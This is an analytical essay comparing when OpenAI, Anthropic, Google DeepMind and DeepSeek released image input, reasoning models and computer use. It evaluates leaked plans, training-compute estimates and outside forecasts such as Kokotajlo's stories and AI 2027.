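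In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck for Anthropic's next funding round. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), the company wanted to raise $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion and 18 months on a model called Claude-Next, which would be ten times as powerful as existing ones. Anthropic expected training to take 10²⁵ FLOP and "tens of thousands of GPUs".

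The compute and the price don't match if the billion dollars was only for the final training run. An A100, the usual training chip at the time, has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the run would take

10²⁵ / (0.4 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

or about 22 million chip-hours. That is three months on 10,000 chips, and at an assumed $2 per chip-hour it costs about $45 million. Most of the billion must have been for other things, such as experiments, staff and hardware.

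OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month before AIwire's report on Claude-Next, without disclosing how much compute it used to train the model. Epoch AI later estimated the figure at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that estimate is right, Anthropic was telling investors that in 18 months it would train Claude-Next with half the compute its main rival had already used, though AIwire thought Claude-Next would be larger than any model at the time.

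Anthropic never released a model called Claude-Next. The 18 months ended in October 2024, when Anthropic launched computer use with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rough outside estimates put that model's training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, so Anthropic probably met its compute target. Nobody can check the promise of ten times the power, because a model's power has no standard unit.

The most quoted line in Anthropic's pitch deck is a forecast that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It's too early to judge the forecast, because it concerns models that come after 2026. DeepSeek's R1 is evidence against it, since it came close to o1 within four months, but the growth of the leading companies supports it. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $4.1 billion when it wrote the deck, and Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65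 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026) shows how much more money it could later spend on chips. The deck was meant to attract investment, and the forecast gave investors a reason to invest immediately.

The reported passages cover one model's size, price and deadline, but not whether image input, longer reasoning or computer use should come first. Claude could read only text until March 2024, more than five months after ChatGPT gained image input, and Anthropic has stayed out of image generation. Its biggest success has been in code. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that although models had improved about as fast as he expected, he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code". His account is easier to believe than most retrospective ones because he is an insider admitting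 that he missed something.

### Amodei's compute memo

In the same interview, Amodei described a memo he wrote at OpenAI called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, he argued that clever methods matter much less than about seven factors: the amount of computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as training grows, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

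Amodei dates the memo to 2017, but he also told Patel that he wrote it just after GPT-1 came out, which was in June 2018. He said he first saw scaling work in 2019, and even then gave it only a 50% chance of leading where he hoped. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said his group recognised the importance of scaling in 2019 and 2020. These dates are compatible if he had the general idea first and the measurements later. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, accepts that his view has not changed since 2017. Sutskever's emails also show that other people at OpenAI held similar views about computing power by mid-2017. A dated copy of the memo would still be much better evidence than Amodei's memory.

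Even if the early date is right, the memo as he describes it doesn't set an order for the capability steps. Pre-training and RL both have objectives that keep working at scale, and in 2017 large-scale RL meant games and robots. Someone who fully agreed with the memo could therefore have funded Dota instead of GPT-1.

Amodei says labs first applied RL to maths competitions, then to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He compares this with the change from GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow set of books, to GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for. He expects wider RL to have the same effect.

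### The Mythos leak

In March 2026, Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left public. In the draft, Anthropic described a model called Claude Mythos as its most powerful yet, warned about the model's ability to attack computer systems, and proposed giving it first to a small group of organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences.

Anthropic did this in April. According to Fortune, only selected users had access at the end of May, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic had said it would develop safeguards against misuse by hackers before a wide release, which it was then promising within weeks. On 9 June it published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

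The leaked plan was accurate, but it was easy to get right because a company drafts an announcement when the model is finished or nearly finished. The draft shows that Anthropic had decided on a limited launch a few weeks ahead, but it doesn't show when Anthropic had decided to build such a model.

### Google DeepMind's single network

DeepMind, which Google merged with its other main AI lab in 2023, came closest to skipping the sequence. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) presented Gato, a 1.2-billion-parameter network that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

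Gato turns all its data into one stream of tokens. Each piece of a word becomes one of 32,000 numbers. A picture becomes a series of squares, 16 pixels on each side. A continuous quantity, such as the force on a robot's joint, becomes one of 1,024 levels. To play a game, Gato usually first receives part of a demonstration and then the current screen. It outputs a button press, receives the resulting screen, and repeats, as a computer-use agent does.

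Reed and colleagues trained Gato to predict the actions in records of good play by RL agents, each a specialist in one task. They did not train Gato itself with RL. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. It matched or beat the average human player in 23 Atari games, though the specialists it had learned from still did better.

These results came from a small model. Reed and colleagues chose its size so that it could control a robot in real time. They trained it for a million steps on batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, which makes about 520 billion tokens. By the formula used for GPT-3,

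C ≈ 6 × (1.2 × 10⁹) × (5.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

or a little over 1% of GPT-3's compute, even though Gato processed more tokens.

In theory, an agent that learns many tasks should get better at each of them, because what it learns about one helps with the others. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a survey of AI for robots and simulated bodies, found that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one framework across tasks. Reed and colleagues expected a larger model and broader data to help, but every control task needed its own expert to supply examples. The web provides text about millions of activities without anyone training an agent for each one, so a lab that began with text could widen its model's range with much less work.

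### From AlphaGo to Gemini

At Google's developer conference in May 2023, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the company's next large model, Gemini, was still in training and had been multimodal from the start. The following month Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, told Wired that Gemini would combine the strengths of systems like AlphaGo with the language abilities of large models. AlphaGo had learned Go partly through reinforcement learning and used tree search to explore possible moves before choosing one.

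Pichai was describing a run already under way, and Google's technical report later confirmed that Gemini had trained jointly on text, images, audio and video. Hassabis was making more of a forecast. The Gemini that Google launched in December 2023 was an ordinary language model in this respect, with no long chain of thought. His idea arrived in stages:

- AlphaCode 2, which Google presented on the same day, used Gemini to write up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filtered them.
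- AlphaProof, from July 2024, combined a language model with the RL method of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero. With a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, from December 2024, was Google's first general reasoning model.

The last of these came 18 months after the interview and 14 weeks after o1-preview. Hassabis had correctly named the direction five months before the press reported on Q✱ and more than a year before OpenAI had a product, but he didn't say when it would arrive or in what form.

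Oriol Vinyals, who co-wrote the Gato paper, later led Gemini's development with Jeff Dean, according to Exame's *Nobel de Química deixa comando do DeepMind em reestruturação do Google* (2026). Both models are single networks trained on several kinds of data. But Gemini left out the game and robot actions that had made Gato an agent, so it is hard to call Gato a plan for Gemini.

Google returned to agents in December 2024. It described Gemini 2.0 as a model for the "agentic era" and gave a few testers Project Mariner, which operates a web browser. The same month it presented Genie 2, a world model that turns one picture into a 3D scene that a person or an agent can move around in. In May 2025 Hassabis wrote that Google was working to extend Gemini itself into a world model, which he considered an important step towards a universal assistant. Genie 3 followed that August.

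A lab can use a world model to train agents. OpenAI's Universe depended on existing programs, few of which came with a reward. A world model could generate unlimited new environments for practice, though someone still has to define success in each one, and an agent may learn the model's mistakes about how objects move. None of the other three labs has given world models a comparable place in its plans. OpenAI closed Sora, and Anthropic never entered the field.

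### DeepSeek's order in Liang's interviews

DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. He had given two media interviews by January 2025, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. He gave them before DeepSeek released the models that made it famous, so they are contemporaneous evidence.

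The earlier interview dates from May 2023, the month High-Flyer named the new company. Liang told Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that large language models were probably a necessary step towards AGI, "so that's where we're going to start, and then we'll do models with vision". He suspected that human thought might be a language process. He also said that DeepSeek would replicate OpenAI's GPT-4 while studying what remained mysterious about it.

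By July 2024 the order was less clear. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that even people inside the company did not agree on a roadmap to AGI. He said DeepSeek had bet on three directions: mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language itself. He compared mathematics and code to Go, saying that a system can check its own answers in them and so teach itself a high level of intelligence. This closely resembles how DeepSeek later trained R1, and he said it two months before OpenAI announced o1.

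The releases mostly followed these priorities. DeepSeek published a coding model and a general language model in November 2023, a maths model in February 2024 and DeepSeek-VL, a small model with image input, in March. Vision came after language, as Liang had said in 2023 it would, but DeepSeek kept it out of its main models. V2, V3 and R1 handled only text, as did V4, released in April 2026.

### How chip limits shaped DeepSeek

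By 2021 High-Flyer had built a cluster with about 10,000 A100s. In October 2022 the United States banned exports of that chip to China. In the 2024 interview with Waves that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but bans on advanced chips were. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones, a factor of two because their model design and training were weaker and another factor of two because they used data less efficiently.

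DeepSeek's best-known technical work reduced the need for chips. A language model stores information about every earlier token in a conversation, and this can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses this information to 5–13% of its usual size, so the same memory holds roughly 8 to 20 times as many conversations. DeepSeek also used a sparse design in V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, reducing the computation per token by a factor of about 18.

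Liang said that a young researcher had the idea for MLA after reviewing how attention mechanisms had developed, and that the company then formed a team that spent months making it work. Liang described DeepSeek's research as bottom-up, with management adding resources once an idea looks promising.

The shortage also gave DeepSeek a reason to work on reasoning early. DeepSeek reports that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 adapted to the export rules, and that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 more, or about 5% as many. These figures leave out failed experiments, but improving the model through reasoning training clearly took less compute than another, larger pre-training run would have.

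A third statement of Liang's priorities became public in July 2026, when a transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors leaked. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates part of it and warns that Liang has not confirmed it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats the leak as genuine and cites a report that Liang paused a new funding round because the leak angered him.

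In the transcript, Liang describes progress as a staircase in which each step uses the ones below it. Language models came first, then the chain of thought, then agents. He expects continual learning next, followed by AI that develops its own successors, and then robots. The first three steps describe what had already happened, and the rest are his forecast at the time. He puts continual learning next because a model capable of it would speed up DeepSeek's own research, so the later steps would take less work. He places world models outside the main sequence for now, and calls multimodality a component that DeepSeek will add. An experimental version of V4 Flash with multimodal input appeared that August.

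According to the transcript, he also said that DeepSeek works out how large a model it can train from the hardware it has, and has never believed that this size is enough. He told investors that the largest American models used around 800 billion parameters for each token, while the Chinese ones used tens of billions. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new processors, fewer than the biggest Chinese internet companies received.

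But chips don't explain all of DeepSeek's delays. Liang said that Chinese developers had worked seriously on high-quality labelled data for only about half a year, and that they were limited by the time this work took, not by money or chips. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. Liang wanted a coding agent before agents for finance or medicine because it can do many different jobs.

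### Release dates compared

The table lists the first version that some of the public could use. It includes previews and paid tests but leaves out trials with invited testers.

| Lab | Image input | Reasoning model | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2023 (ChatGPT) | September 2024 (o1-preview) | January 2025 (Operator) |
| Anthropic | March 2024 (Claude 3) | February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | October 2024 (test version for developers) |
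| Google DeepMind | July 2023 (the Bard chatbot, using Google Lens); December 2023 (Gemini) | December 2024 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | May 2025 (Project Mariner, for US subscribers) |
| DeepSeek | March 2024 (DeepSeek-VL); August 2026 in the V4 line | November 2024 (R1-Lite-Preview) | No product of its own identified |

Some of the ranking depends on definitions. Google was first with image input if Bard counts, but Bard relied on a separate image-recognition system. If only a lab's main models count, DeepSeek had a reasoning model almost two years before it had image input.

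The gaps between labs are shortest for reasoning. R1-Lite-Preview followed o1-preview after 69 days, Google's reasoning model after 98 days, and Anthropic's after 165 days. For computer use, OpenAI followed Anthropic after 93 days, and Google did so after about seven months.

### Prerequisites, imitation or moving staff

Short gaps could mean that the labs depended on the same technical ingredients and acquired them at about the same time. They could also mean that the labs copied one another, or that researchers changed jobs and took their knowledge with them.

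If one step requires another, no lab should be able to take them in reverse order. All three labs with a computer-use product had image input first, as expected for an agent that works from screenshots. But Anthropic launched computer use without a reasoning model, so a first agent can't have strictly required one, even if reasoning makes agents better.

DeepSeek is the most useful case for telling the explanations apart, because staff from American labs are unlikely to have brought it the method. Liang said in 2024 that the team behind V2 included nobody who had returned from overseas. DeepSeek's RL algorithm and Liang's bet on mathematics and code were public before o1-preview, so the company did not get the direction from o1. It could still have got the direction from published papers, including OpenAI's work on verifiers, or from press reports about Q✱.

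DeepSeek released its preview 69 days after o1-preview, which is too soon for it to have started from nothing but doesn't rule out imitation. OpenAI needed about ten months to get from conclusive results to o1-preview, but a follower that already has a good base model and working RL code can move much faster, especially once it knows that the approach works. DeepSeek could have had a small existing project and assigned far more people and chips to it the week after o1 came out.

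A rival's launch can also lead a lab to release nearly finished work early, so launch dates can fall within a few months of each other even if the projects began years apart. DeepSeek called its model a preview and Google called its own experimental, which suggests that neither company considered its model finished. Noam Brown said that a rival lab, which he didn't name, changed its whole research agenda after o1, which suggests that at least one lab did more than move up a release.

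Anthropic is the clearest example of people taking knowledge from one lab to another. Its founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this group had been among the first to recognise scaling. Bob McGrew recalled that one of two colleagues working on computer use at OpenAI later went to Anthropic, which could help explain why the two labs launched agents three months apart.

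More researchers moved in 2026. According to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026), Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. In August Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind, and Exame reported that Dean and Vinyals were leaving to start a company with Alphabet as an investor. These moves came too late to explain any date in the table. They could help explain later dates if outsiders can find out what the receiving labs were working on before the researchers arrived.

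In 2026, Liang and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki both named continual learning as a step. Nobody has completed it, so there is no product to copy, and their agreement suggests that their models have the same weakness. But leaders of these companies also read each other's interviews, which could explain the agreement too. Amodei seemed less concerned about continual learning, telling Patel that models already learn and adapt well within a long context.

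Internal records could settle much of this. If a lab's requests for chips to train reasoning models rose steadily through 2024, it was probably following its own results, but if they jumped in the second half of September, it was probably reacting to o1. Similar arbitrary choices in two labs' methods would suggest copying or shared staff, while different methods with the same result would suggest independent work. The methods behind o1 and R1 can't yet be compared this way because only DeepSeek has published its own.

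## How outsiders reconstruct the plans, and how accurate they are

OpenAI has never disclosed how much computing it used to train GPT-4. The figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that appears in news reports, academic papers and policy documents comes from a leak.

### The GPT-4 estimate

In July 2023 Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, described the model from information that they said came from many sources. They wrote for paying subscribers of the newsletter SemiAnalysis, but the details were on Twitter within a day. LongPort (2023) repeated the figures for the training run, which were about 25,000 A100 chips, 90 to 100 days, and a utilisation of 32% to 36%. With 95 days, 35% utilisation and the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the total is

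25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about 70 times GPT-3's compute. That roughly fits Patel and Wong's claim that OpenAI had wanted to scale up a hundredfold.

The table varies the inputs. The last two rows use wider guesses about the chips and the days, and the 30–50% utilisation that Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives as typical of large runs.

| Assumptions | Chips | Days | Utilisation | FLOP |
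|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked figures, low end | 25,000 | 90 | 32% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Leaked figures, high end | 25,000 | 100 | 36% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Wider range, low end | 20,000 | 80 | 30% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Wider range, high end | 30,000 | 110 | 50% | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

The leak also allows a check by the other formula, 6 × N × D. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 16 "experts" of 111 billion each. Only two experts process any given token, and OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens. That gives

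6 × (2 × 1.11 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is slightly low because it leaves out the parts of the network that every token passes through.

The two results agree well, but they use numbers from the same leak, and someone who knew both formulas could have invented numbers that made the results agree. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't settle the matter either, because it relies on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, which means the true figure could be up to 31 times higher or lower. If that range is taken literally, GPT-4 might have used only twice as much compute as GPT-3. That is hard to believe, so the label probably overstates the uncertainty here.

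An earlier rumour shows how figures can seem to confirm each other. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. That makes 1.76 trillion parameters, almost the same total as in July. But if two of those larger experts processed each token, training on the same 13 trillion tokens would have taken 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that such information gets passed around. If he and Hotz heard it from the same person, his reply is not independent confirmation.

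The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Every row of the table is above that threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't matter for that purpose. It matters a good deal when the estimate is used as a unit. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, counted how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month. If GPT-4 took 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the count falls to about ten.

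According to The Decoder's account of the GPT-4 leak, the model's image input came from a separate vision encoder, and OpenAI trained the model on about 2 trillion more tokens after adding it. With this design, OpenAI could have decided on image input later than if it had mixed images into the main training run from the start.

### Prices, credits and hidden commands

Patel and Wong also argued from GPT-4's speed. To write a token, the chips have to read from memory every parameter that the model uses for it. A trillion parameters of two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. A server with eight H100 chips can read about 27 terabytes a second, so it could write around 13 tokens a second for one user. Patel and Wong thought a service needed up to 33 to keep ahead of fast readers. OpenAI was already serving GPT-4 at reading speed on the older A100, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, so Patel and Wong concluded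 that the model must be sparse.

GPT-4's speed implies that it is a sparse model only if we already know that it has more than a trillion parameters. A dense model with 200 billion parameters would explain the speed equally well. Prices are even weaker evidence, because a company can sell at a loss to gain customers or charge a lot when it has no competitor.

When a lab discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median of these estimates. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the true figures for several models and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

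The outside estimate for GPT-4.5 also seems to be far off. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, but OpenAI's chief system architect said the company had aimed for about a tenfold increase. Both figures could be right if his included gains from better methods as well as raw compute.

The method doesn't work for reasoning models, because a model that thinks for longer scores higher without any extra training. Epoch AI therefore gives no number for o1 or o3. Its best evidence for how they differ is a graph from an OpenAI livestream, on which o3 appears to have had ten times as much reasoning training as o1, though the presenters didn't explain the axis. The forum post *o3* quotes OpenAI as saying that o3 came from "further scaling up RL beyond o1", but points out that o3 could still have had a new base model.

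Other clues concern people and products:

- **Author lists** show who worked on what. OpenAI's credits for o1 name Ilya Sutskever among the foundational contributors, though he had left four months earlier, which supports Noam Brown's account of his early role. Credits rarely say when the work took place.
- **Job advertisements** reveal intentions before there is a product. In January 2025 OpenAI advertised for engineers to join a new robotics team. But a company can advertise a post and never fill it, or fill it and close the team a year later.
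- **Product code** gives away launches. Days before Operator came out, the software engineer Tibor Blaho found hidden commands in ChatGPT's desktop app for switching it on and forcing it to quit. Clues of this kind are very reliable, but they appear so late that they say little about a plan.

### What analysts got wrong about o1

OpenAI published o1's results in September 2024 but not the algorithm behind them. Five days later, a blogger guessed in *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (2024) that the company had added a training stage that generated reasoning by something like Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo used this kind of search, in which the program estimates how good each branch is and spends more effort on the promising ones. In a maths problem, each branch would be a possible next step in the solution.

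Other outsiders tried to reproduce o1. In the four weeks after its launch, Qin, Li and colleagues (*O1 Replication Journey*, 2024) worked on a system that used a tree of reasoning steps and a process-level reward model, which scores each step. They turned the trees into continuous texts that kept the dead ends and corrections, then trained a model on only 327 examples. That model did over 8% better on the MATH problems than one trained on direct solutions. They believed this training method was "the most crucial component of O1 technology that we have successfully decoded".

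In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling of Search and Learning* that o1 probably used step-by-step rewards for mathematics and code, and that search was crucial both in training the model and in answering questions. They argued, sensibly, that sampling whole chains of thought at random might waste most of the effort, because a long chain can go wrong in many places, and that a search guided by step scores would waste less. They said openly that this was speculation, but the study guide *Primers • OpenAI o1* states as fact that o1 refines its answers "through real-time search, similar to AlphaGo's approach".

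The circumstantial evidence also pointed to tree search. Q✱ sounded like A✱, a well-known search algorithm. OpenAI's main public paper on reasoning was about grading individual steps. Brown had made his name with poker programs that search before they act. Many outsiders reasonably expected tree search based on the staff and their publications.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, guessed in his first article on o1 that OpenAI rewarded each reasoning step during training and ran a shallow search when the model answered. He took this back in December in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, arguing that RL on final answers might be enough.

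Lambert had to explain OpenAI's graph of accuracy rising with thinking time, which looked as if somebody had changed a setting to make the model search harder. He showed how to draw such a graph without that setting, by asking the model each question many times, sorting the answers by length and calculating the accuracy for each length. For example, a model might answer one question 90 times and get 9 of the 30 shortest answers right, 15 of the 30 middle ones and 21 of the 30 longest. Accuracy would rise with length from 30% to 50% to 70%, even though the model only wrote out answers and did no separate search. The comparison needs enough short and long answers to every question to separate the effect of thinking from the difficulty of the questions.

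Lambert also had a result from his own work on the open model Tülu 3. When he and his colleagues ran RL on final answers for too long, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer, though nobody had given it a tree or a reward for checking.

OpenAI staff briefly said much the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that Nat McAleese described the o-series as still "just" large language models, trained with RL. Taking OpenAI's statements literally would have helped in September, too. A reader commented under Lambert's article that OpenAI had called o1 a model and not a system, and that each sample chain of thought it published ran as a single sequence from start to finish.

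R1 then matched o1 without tree search or step rewards, beating it on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. A few days later, Mark Chen of OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek had independently found "some of the core ideas" behind o1. Other groups repeated the method. Lewis Tunstall, who works on open models at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the evidence was now fairly clear that pure RL can give very high performance (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

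So the guess that o1 searches a tree while it answers was almost certainly wrong. The guess about step rewards is harder to dismiss, because a model that is "just" a language model when it answers could still have been trained with step rewards or search, and Chen's "some" is consistent with that. Even in his revised version, Lambert thought OpenAI used other models to find where a failed chain went wrong and to write a better continuation, which DeepSeek showed was unnecessary.

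The replications establish what is sufficient to build a model like o1. Only OpenAI's records could establish what it did.

### Five plans scored

The table scores five of the plans described earlier: Sutskever's email to Musk and Brockman, Altman's remarks in London, the ChatGPT strategy paper, Altman's roadmap for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and OpenAI's targets for automated research.

| Plan | Right about order | Right about date | Still open |
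|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | No | No | No |
| May 2023 | Partly | Yes | No |
| Late 2024 | None given | Yes | Partly |
| February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| October 2025 | Too early | Disputed | Yes |

A plan is right about order if its items arrived in the sequence it gave. It is right about date if at least three-quarters of its items arrived in the stated period, counting previews and partial versions. It is still open if a deadline has not yet passed or if the wording leaves the result in dispute. An item that misses its deadline is closed, even if it may still arrive later.

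Some of these verdicts are judgment calls. The 2017 email's order is marked "No" rather than "None given" because the email gave four achievements the same deadline, which implied that they would arrive at about the same time. Robotics hasn't arrived, and the others came years apart.

The May 2023 plan put image input for developers last. OpenAI released a preview of it in November 2023, along with some of the items the plan had placed earlier, and the full version the next April. If previews count as releases, the plan looks accurate on dates but not on order. Counting only full releases would make the order look more accurate but move some of the 2023 items into 2024.

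The February 2025 roadmap has the best score, but that score is the least meaningful because the roadmap ranked only two models. Random guessing would put two items in the right order half the time, but four items only one time in 24. The table omits Altman's promises about o3 and about the last model without a chain of thought, which he broke within weeks, because they concern neither order nor date. The late 2024 paper did well on dates because most of its promises were only to start things.

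The plans with good scores extended at most about a year and a half ahead and often covered work already in progress. The 2017 email extended three years ahead and failed on both counts. Shorter-range plans would be expected to be more accurate, but this is a small sample of five plans that happened to become public. None of them ranked image input, reasoning and computer use before any of the three existed, which would have been a real test of foresight about their order.

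### Three forecasts from outside

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an outside researcher who joined OpenAI the following year, came close to predicting the order of the steps in a year-by-year story called *What 2026 looks like*. In the story, the big labs have models trained on images as well as text in 2022, and they tune them as chatbots. In 2023 the models are larger and the excitement is enormous. In 2024 the labs stop making them much bigger. By 2025 it is fashionable to let models run for longer before they answer, and labs are using RL to turn them into agents. The AI assistant arrives in 2026.

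Kokotajlo's predicted order is very close to what happened, and much closer than Sutskever's in 2017. Several of his dates are also close. He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Google used about that much for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it announced in December 2023 and released in February 2024, though OpenAI may have used several times as much for GPT-4.5 during 2024.

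He wrongly expected engineers to make models think for longer by arranging many calls to a model in elaborate "bureaucracies", whereas o1 wrote one long chain of thought. Like the analysts of 2024, he imagined a more complex design than the problem needed. He also expected AI to match human experts at the game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero was playing at a strong human level by November 2022.

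Kokotajlo had an advantage over Sutskever because he was writing a year after GPT-3 and could extrapolate from it. Even so, his story shows an informed outsider could work out much of the sequence in 2021 without an internal roadmap. This makes Bob McGrew's claim that the order was obvious inside OpenAI more plausible, but it also makes OpenAI's foresight less impressive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had only recently become an outsider when he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, having worked at OpenAI until that spring. He expected AI to be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, partly through more compute and better algorithms and partly through "unhobbling", or removing the limits that keep a capable model from being useful. The three such changes he named were giving the model the background knowledge a new employee picks up in the first months, letting it think for much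 longer, and letting it use a computer.

OpenAI released o1 three months later, and Anthropic offered computer use the month after that. But Aschenbrenner didn't say which would come first. By June 2024 the press had already written about Q✱ and OpenAI's agents, so naming them took little foresight. The background knowledge is still mostly missing. His date for the automated researcher can't be judged yet, and OpenAI's target is now March 2028.

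*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, is the easiest of the three to grade because it includes numbers. For example, it predicted that agents would complete 65% of OSWorld's tasks by mid-2025. The best score a company had reported that May was 42.9%, and agents didn't pass 65% until after September, several months late.

Early in 2026 the group behind the scenario graded its predictions for 2025. It found that the measurable ones had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the others were roughly on track. In the scenario, an AI better than the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would take

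23 / 0.65 ≈ 35 months

and arrive around March 2028. This assumes that the delay stays in proportion. In the scenario, AI increasingly speeds up its own development, so a slow start could cause a longer delay later. The forecasters were also marking their own work. Still, they had published numbers that could embarrass them, and then reported that they had been too fast.

### Hindsight, survivors and interested witnesses

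In hindsight, R1 made it seem obvious that o1 was a language model trained with RL. Yet three days after R1's release, the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published an interview with the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati titled *Do o1 models search?*, and that was still a reasonable question. A historian who read only what people wrote after that week would wrongly conclude that nobody had seriously believed o1 used tree search, so earlier sources are needed too.

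Leaks that come true are also remembered longer than those that don't. People still cite the reports on Strawberry and on OpenAI's agents, but fewer remember the leaks in Romero (2024), *GPT-5*, a 14,000-word survey of what was known about the model in April 2024. In March, search engines had picked up what seemed to be an OpenAI page announcing GPT-4.5, with a knowledge cut-off of June 2024. The same month, Business Insider cited two people familiar with the company as saying that GPT-5 would probably come out that summer, though Altman had just said in an interview that he didn't know when it would.

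Romero read this material carefully and noticed that the report and the interview contradicted each other. He added the half-year between the end of GPT-4's training and its first public use in Microsoft's Bing to April, and estimated that GPT-5 would arrive in October at the earliest. He bet that GPT-4.5 or something like it would come out in the summer and GPT-5 after the American elections in November. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. The sources may still have described OpenAI's schedule correctly, because Orion was meant to be GPT-5 and fell short. A list of leaks that came true would omit leaks that described a plan accurately if the plan was not carried out.

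The same selection affects forecasts. *What 2026 looks like* is famous because so much of it happened. Nobody has counted the stories about the 2020s that other people posted in 2021, so it is hard to know how much of Kokotajlo's success was luck.

The dispute over R1 shows the problem of relying on witnesses who have a stake in the answer. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had proof that DeepSeek had used its models for distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" of it. Fortune (2025) reported that he was referring to OpenAI's evidence and gave no details, so his statement does not independently confirm OpenAI's claim.

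OpenAI had an obvious reason to make the claim, since a cheap rival looks less threatening, and its method less impressive, if it learned from OpenAI's answers. Yann LeCun attributed DeepSeek's success to open research, but he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away. Chen's acknowledgement that DeepSeek had found some of the ideas independently is more convincing than either claim, because it fit poorly with what OpenAI, his own company, was telling the press that week.

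The suspicion came from an interested party, but it had a basis, since DeepSeek itself admitted that its training data contained some answers from OpenAI's models. Tunstall said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples. He relied instead on replications by other labs, which don't require trusting either company and which suggested that the recipe works without those examples.

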